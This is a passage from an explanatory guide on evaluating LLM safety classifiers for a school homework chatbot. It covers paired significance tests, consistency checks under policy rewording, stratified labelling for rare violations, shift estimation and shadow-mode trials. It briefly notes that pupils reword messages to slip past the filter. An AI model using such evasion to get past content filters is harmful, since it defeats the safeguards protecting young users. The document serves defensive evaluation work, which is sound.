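The company also has to compute the same measure as the developers. In an outside test of ShieldGemma 27B on six datasets, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average AU-PRC of 71.8 and an average F1 of 35.7. Google's published F1 scores are between 73 and 83, but those are optimal F1s, and some of the datasets differ. A company that compared its ordinary F1 with Google's scores could mistake the gap for a fault.

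A repeat run seldom gives exactly the published figure, because computers round numbers differently depending on which requests they process together. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured this effect with a small general model on 3,380 questions in maths, coding and general knowledge. Restarting the software switched 1.38% of the answers between right and wrong, and sending the same questions in a different order switched 1.72%. The switches went in both directions, so accuracy moved by less than half a percentage point. If the company uses the developers' own test items and its score differs from theirs by several points, rounding is an unlikely cause. If it uses a different sample of 1,000 similar items, a difference of about 2 points could be due to chance.

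In the invented case, the developers report an F1 of 0.84 for harassment, and the company's first run gives 0.71. The company then finds that its software had wrapped the prompt in its own chat template. With the developers' template, the F1 is 0.83, which is close enough to continue.

### Changing one condition at a time

The company now collects 1,000 messages, and its raters label them under all five policies. Half break at least one policy, a share the company could reach only by drawing on pupils' complaints. It runs each message through five separate calls, flagging it if any call returns "Yes", and then through one combined prompt. The policy wording, weights and threshold stay the same. Comparing the combined prompt with just one of the five calls would be unfair, since false positives add up over separate calls.

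| | Combined prompt right | Combined prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls right | 850 | 60 |
| Separate calls wrong | 20 | 70 |

Accuracy is 91.0% with separate calls and 87.0% with the combined prompt, a fall of 4.0 points. The 850 messages that both set-ups got right and the 70 that both got wrong add equally to both figures, so the whole difference comes from the other 80. If the set-ups were equally accurate, each of these 80 messages would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. A split of 60 to 20 would then be very unlikely. McNemar's test measures how unlikely. With *b* = 60 and *c* = 20, and a small correction because counts are whole numbers, its statistic is

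$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{39^2}{80} \approx 19.0$$

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and 19.0 corresponds to a probability of about 0.00001. The total of *n* = 1,000 messages matters only for the size of the difference. Its 95% interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 4.0 \pm 1.7 \text{ points}$$

or about 2.3 to 5.7 points. If the company had tested the two set-ups on different samples of 1,000 messages, the interval would have been 1.3 to 6.7, because one sample might have been harder than the other.

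Smaller differences need many more messages. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* when a share *q* of the results changes, the company needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,q}{d^2}$$

With *q* at 8%, this comes to about 400 messages for a difference of 4 points, 1,600 for 2 points and 6,300 for 1 point. Thomas and colleagues had 20,000 comments per policy, enough to show that adding five sample comments to the harassment prompt lowered text-unicorn's accuracy by 1.0 point. 1,000 comments would probably have been too few to detect that difference.

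The company should also count violations and harmless messages separately. Suppose 45 of the 500 violations were classified correctly only with separate calls and 5 only with the combined prompt, while for harmless messages both counts were 15. Recall has then fallen from 90% to 82%, and the false positive rate has stayed at 8%. The 4-point fall in accuracy would understate the harm to a service used mainly to catch violations.

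McNemar's test can give a result near zero even when individual answers have changed. When Rane stored the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers, 63 wrong answers became right and 61 right answers became wrong. Accuracy was practically the same (p = 0.93), but 3.7% of the questions had a different outcome. If an update had this effect on a classifier, the chatbot would block some pupils' harmless questions that it used to answer, while the average score would barely change.

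Two conditions may also interact, so their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the combined prompt lowers the score by 4 points on short messages, and pasted essays lower it by 3 points with separate calls. Together they might lower it by about 7 points, or by 15 if the classifier can handle long rules or a long text but not both. The company should therefore test each change alone and then all of them together.

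*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) gives a real example of an interaction between model and policy. General language models judged records of AI agents against a written policy, which was then reworded without changing its meaning. Of the four main models, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording one policy, with about 1% of its verdicts changing beyond the usual noise, but the most affected by rewording another, at about 6%. A user of the second policy who relied on results from the first would therefore have chosen the model most sensitive to rewording.

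### Checks that need no labels

The company can run some checks on unlabelled messages by changing the prompt in ways that should not change the verdict. It can reorder the five policies or add one that cannot apply, such as a rule about parking. It can also split the combined prompt into two, one with two policies and one with three. The combined prompt should flag a message exactly when at least one of the smaller prompts does, because together they cover the same five policies. Wherever the results differ, at least one verdict must be wrong.

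If *D* is the share of messages whose verdict changes, and *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> are the error rates of the two set-ups, then

$$|e_1 - e_2| \le D \le e_1 + e_2$$

In the company's paired test, *D* was 8%. Even without labels, the company would have known that the two accuracies differ by at most 8 points and that the error rates add up to at least 8%. The actual figures were 4 points and 22%. If only 1% of verdicts changed, the combined prompt's accuracy could be at most 1 point lower. But if only 1% of messages break a policy, the combined prompt could still miss every violation the separate calls caught. The company should read the messages whose verdicts changed, since there are few of them.

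A user first needs to know how many verdicts change when the prompt stays the same. Weng and colleagues reran identical prompts with the models' randomness setting at zero, and 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts still differed between runs. Rewording the policy changed 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, but 6.8% changed without any rewording, so most of the model's apparent sensitivity to rewording was variation between runs. One repeat run may not be enough to measure this variation. Rane restarted the software three times and found that between 25 and 62 of the 3,380 results differed, depending on which two runs he compared. He recommends at least three runs.

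Reordering the policies changed many verdicts in the tests by Li and colleagues described earlier, and other small edits can change verdicts too. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and notes about a review committee to the policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Moving a policy's exceptions from the middle of the text to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the usual noise. A company whose rule against sexual content makes an exception for biology homework can test whether moving that exception changes the verdicts.

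Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate, since a program that labels every message "safe" passes all of these checks. Weng and colleagues therefore also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should alter the verdict. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the models responded to what the policy required.

Li and colleagues' classifier, LPG, shows why such a counter-test is needed. They designed it to name the rule that a text breaks, to address the problem of classifiers ignoring the specific rule. Sadhu and colleagues found that it named the right rule 91% to 95% of the time. But when they reversed that rule so that it permitted the behaviour, LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. It apparently identified the relevant rule and then judged whether the text sounded like a violation.

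To test this more strictly, Sadhu and colleagues built sets of two rules and two cases in which each rule forbids what the other allows. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days and the other to keep them for at least 90 days, while the cases describe records kept for 30 and for 400 days. The right answer depends on both the rule and the case. LPG got all four combinations right in 1% of the sets, while random guessing would get 6%. A general model that had to answer with a single word got none. The same model got 74% right on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason in writing first, so the task is solvable. The company can write a dozen such sets for its cheating policy in an afternoon, for instance with one rule that forbids help with past exam papers and another that allows it.

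### Labelling real messages when violations are rare

Half the messages in the company's test set broke a policy, but in real traffic perhaps 1% do. A random sample of 1,000 real messages would contain about ten violations. If the classifier caught eight of them, its true recall could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

The company can learn more from the same amount of labelling if it samples by score. It runs the combined prompt on a week's 100,000 stored messages and sorts them into three bands by score. Raters then label a random sample from each band without seeing the scores.

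| Score | Messages | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 (flagged) | 2,000 | 400 | 160 | 800 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 8,000 | 400 | 10 | 200 |
| Below 0.1 | 90,000 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 170 violations that the raters found, the classifier had flagged 160, or 94%. This badly overstates recall, because the raters saw a fifth of the flagged messages but only a twentieth of those in the middle band. Each labelled message therefore has to count for all the messages it represents. If band *h* has *N<sub>h</sub>* messages, and raters find *v<sub>h</sub>* violations among *n<sub>h</sub>* labelled ones, then

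$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{flagged}} N_h v_h / n_h}{\sum_{\text{all}} N_h v_h / n_h} = \frac{800}{800+200+0} = 80\%$$

The estimate of zero for the lowest band is uncertain. If a share *p* of its messages were violations, the chance of finding none in *n* random messages would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

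This is called the rule of three. No errors in 300 items means that the error rate is probably below 1%, and none in 3,000 means it is probably below 0.1%. In the company's lowest band, no violations in 800 messages means that the violation rate is probably below 0.375%, which could still be 337 violations among 90,000 messages. Recall might then be as low as 60%. Labelling 3,000 messages from this band instead, and again finding no violations, would raise the lower limit on recall to 73%.

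The rule bounds the error rate only for the kind of item in the sample. If the company checked 300 random messages and found no errors, the overall error rate would probably be below 1%. But only about three of those messages would be violations, so the company would learn almost nothing about recall. To show that the classifier probably misses less than 1% of violations, the company would need to test it on 300 violations and find that it caught them all.

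Raters' mistakes matter most in the lowest band. If raters wrongly marked 1% of its 800 labelled messages as violations, those eight mistakes would add 900 violations to the estimated total, and the estimated recall would drop from 80% to 42%. Mistakes on this scale are plausible. When Thomas and colleagues rechecked 100 comments that Google's raters had called harmless, they disagreed with the label on 8 and couldn't judge another 15 without the surrounding conversation. The researchers weren't trained raters, so some of the mistakes may have been theirs. A second rater should check every violation found among low-scoring messages, and both raters should see the surrounding conversation.

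The unlabelled messages can make such estimates more precise. Prediction-powered inference makes a first estimate from a model's predicted labels for all the traffic, then uses the human labels to correct it. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends this method to true and false positive rates and to AUC. The paper's examples use simulated data and wine ratings, so the method's benefit for rare violations still needs testing.

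### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Other methods use only old labelled data and new unlabelled messages. They depend on assumptions about what has changed, and several of those assumptions do not hold for the homework chatbot.

Importance weighting, one of the methods reviewed in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), gives more weight to labelled messages that resemble the new traffic. If long messages make up 5% of the labelled set and 30% of the traffic, each long one counts six times. This works only if the same text would still get the same label. Under the company's new policy on cheating, some labels change. A request for the answers to tomorrow's exam was harmless under the other four policies but violates the new one. Weighting also can't make up for kinds of message that the labelled set lacks, such as 2,000-word essays.

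A second group of methods assumes that only the share of violations has changed, while violations and harmless messages each look as they did before. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents one such method. In the simplest version, a classifier with recall *R* and false positive rate *f* flags a share *s* of the traffic, and the share of violations is

$$\pi = \frac{s - f}{R - f}$$

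The combined prompt had a recall of 82% and a false positive rate of 8% on the company's test set, and it flagged 2% of the week's traffic. The formula gives −8%, which is impossible, so the assumption must be wrong, most likely because everyday homework questions are easier to recognise as harmless than the messages in the test set. The error would have been harder to notice if the prompt had flagged 10% of the traffic, because the formula would then have given a believable 2.7%, whether or not that was true.

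A user can also take the classifier's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated on the new messages, which Liu and colleagues' results make unlikely for many safety classifiers.

*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that unlabelled data usually can't show which of these assumptions holds. If the share of flagged messages doubles in May, pupils may be cheating more, or they may be revising from past papers, which the classifier mistakes for cheating. The scores could look the same in both cases, so somebody would have to read the messages to find out.

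### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Sometimes nobody is allowed to read the messages, for example because a contract with the schools forbids it. For this situation, *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests a second model that is given a text and the classifier's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. The Microsoft team used leave-one-dataset-out testing on 13 public datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless prompts.

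The baseline is to trust every verdict, so it is right as often as the classifier is. The table shows how many points the second model gained over this baseline, and on how many of the 13 datasets it did better. The GPT-5.4 column gives the best result from three ways of prompting that model with ten labelled examples. Phi-4 is a smaller model that the team trained for the task. The last column is for a small network that receives only a scrambled numerical representation of the text, for cases where even a machine is not allowed to read the message.

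| Classifier | Accuracy of its verdicts | GPT-5.4 | Phi-4 | Fingerprint only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | +25.8 (11 of 13) | +14.8 (9 of 13) | +0.9 (6 of 13) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | +11.2 (6 of 13) | +8.2 (8 of 13) | −0.5 (5 of 13) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | +13.6 (9 of 13) | +6.8 (7 of 13) | +3.1 (7 of 13) |

The average gains are large, but they don't occur on every dataset. With Qwen3Guard, GPT-5.4 did better than the baseline on fewer than half of the datasets. Even with Granite Guardian, where it helped most, it didn't improve results on a collection of email attacks or on a set of ordinary harmless prompts, the kind that make up most messages to a homework chatbot.

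GPT-5.4 may also have gained by being the better classifier. There are only two labels, so anyone who knows the verdict and whether it is right also knows the true label. Predicting Granite Guardian's errors is therefore the same task as classifying the texts from scratch. GPT-5.4's accuracy was between 76% and 84% for all three classifiers, as one would expect if it mostly classified the texts itself. Faulkner and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's predictions with trusting every verdict. A comparison with GPT-5.4 classifying the texts directly would show whether seeing the first verdict adds anything. If it doesn't, a company that can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every message could use it as the filter.

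The second models can rank verdicts by how likely they are to be right. The best of them could pick out 24% to 36% of a classifier's verdicts, depending on the classifier, with an error rate of at most 10%. The rest would have to go to a stronger filter. The models that produced probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of at least 20 points, so an accuracy estimate based on the average probability could be wrong by that much. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend CorrectGuard for ranking verdicts and warn against using it to estimate a classifier's overall accuracy. If the schools allowed people to read a few hundred messages, the ranking could help the company choose which ones, provided that it weighted the results to correct for that selection.

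### A trial run, and tests after updates

The last check before launch is to run the new set-up on live messages and record its verdicts without acting on them, which engineers call shadow mode. For a month, the homework company continues to act on the verdicts from the five separate calls while also running the combined prompt on the same messages. For every message it stores both verdicts, the scores, the threshold, and the versions of the model, template and policies. Raters label a sample from each score band. They also label every message on which the two set-ups disagree, or a random sample of these if there are too many.

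Thomas and colleagues tested their combined prompt for more than 20 policies this way at Google. Over 30 days, they sent 2,700 reported items to both text-unicorn and the human raters, and only the raters' decisions took effect. About 90% of reports in that queue are unfounded, so the sample probably contained about 270 violations. The recall of 95.1% mentioned earlier therefore has a margin of error of roughly 2 to 3 points.

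That result also doesn't mean the model applied 20 policies accurately. The team had noticed that it did worse with long policies, so they made the rules shorter and much broader. For example, they might replace rules against dehumanising or stereotyping people because of their race with a rule against any mention of a person's race. Broader rules catch more violations but also more harmless comments, which Google could accept because human raters checked whatever the model flagged. A homework chatbot that used such a rule to block messages automatically would refuse to discuss the civil rights movement.

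Before the trial, the company should decide what result it would accept, for instance a loss of recall of no more than 3 points, and allow for an unclear outcome. Rane's rule for approving a change to the software can return pass, fail or inconclusive. Even with 3,380 questions, five of the seven settings that should have made no difference were inconclusive. If the interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a loss of 6, the company needs more labels or should keep the separate calls. A trial in shadow mode also can't show how pupils will react once the filter blocks them. Some will reword their messages until one gets through.

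The trial's results apply only to the versions the company tested. Thomas and colleagues warn that a prompt developed for one version of a model may work less well with the next, and advise keeping the prompt and a test set for comparison. The company should rerun its 1,000 labelled messages whenever it changes the weights, the template, the policies or the software that runs the model. It can then compare the old and new verdicts with McNemar's test. It should also reset the threshold using stored harmless messages, as Shire and Kim did after updates. Pupils' slang and ways of cheating will change too, so the company needs to label some fresh messages every term. It should keep these apart from the original 1,000, or it couldn't tell whether a lower score came from the update or from harder messages.
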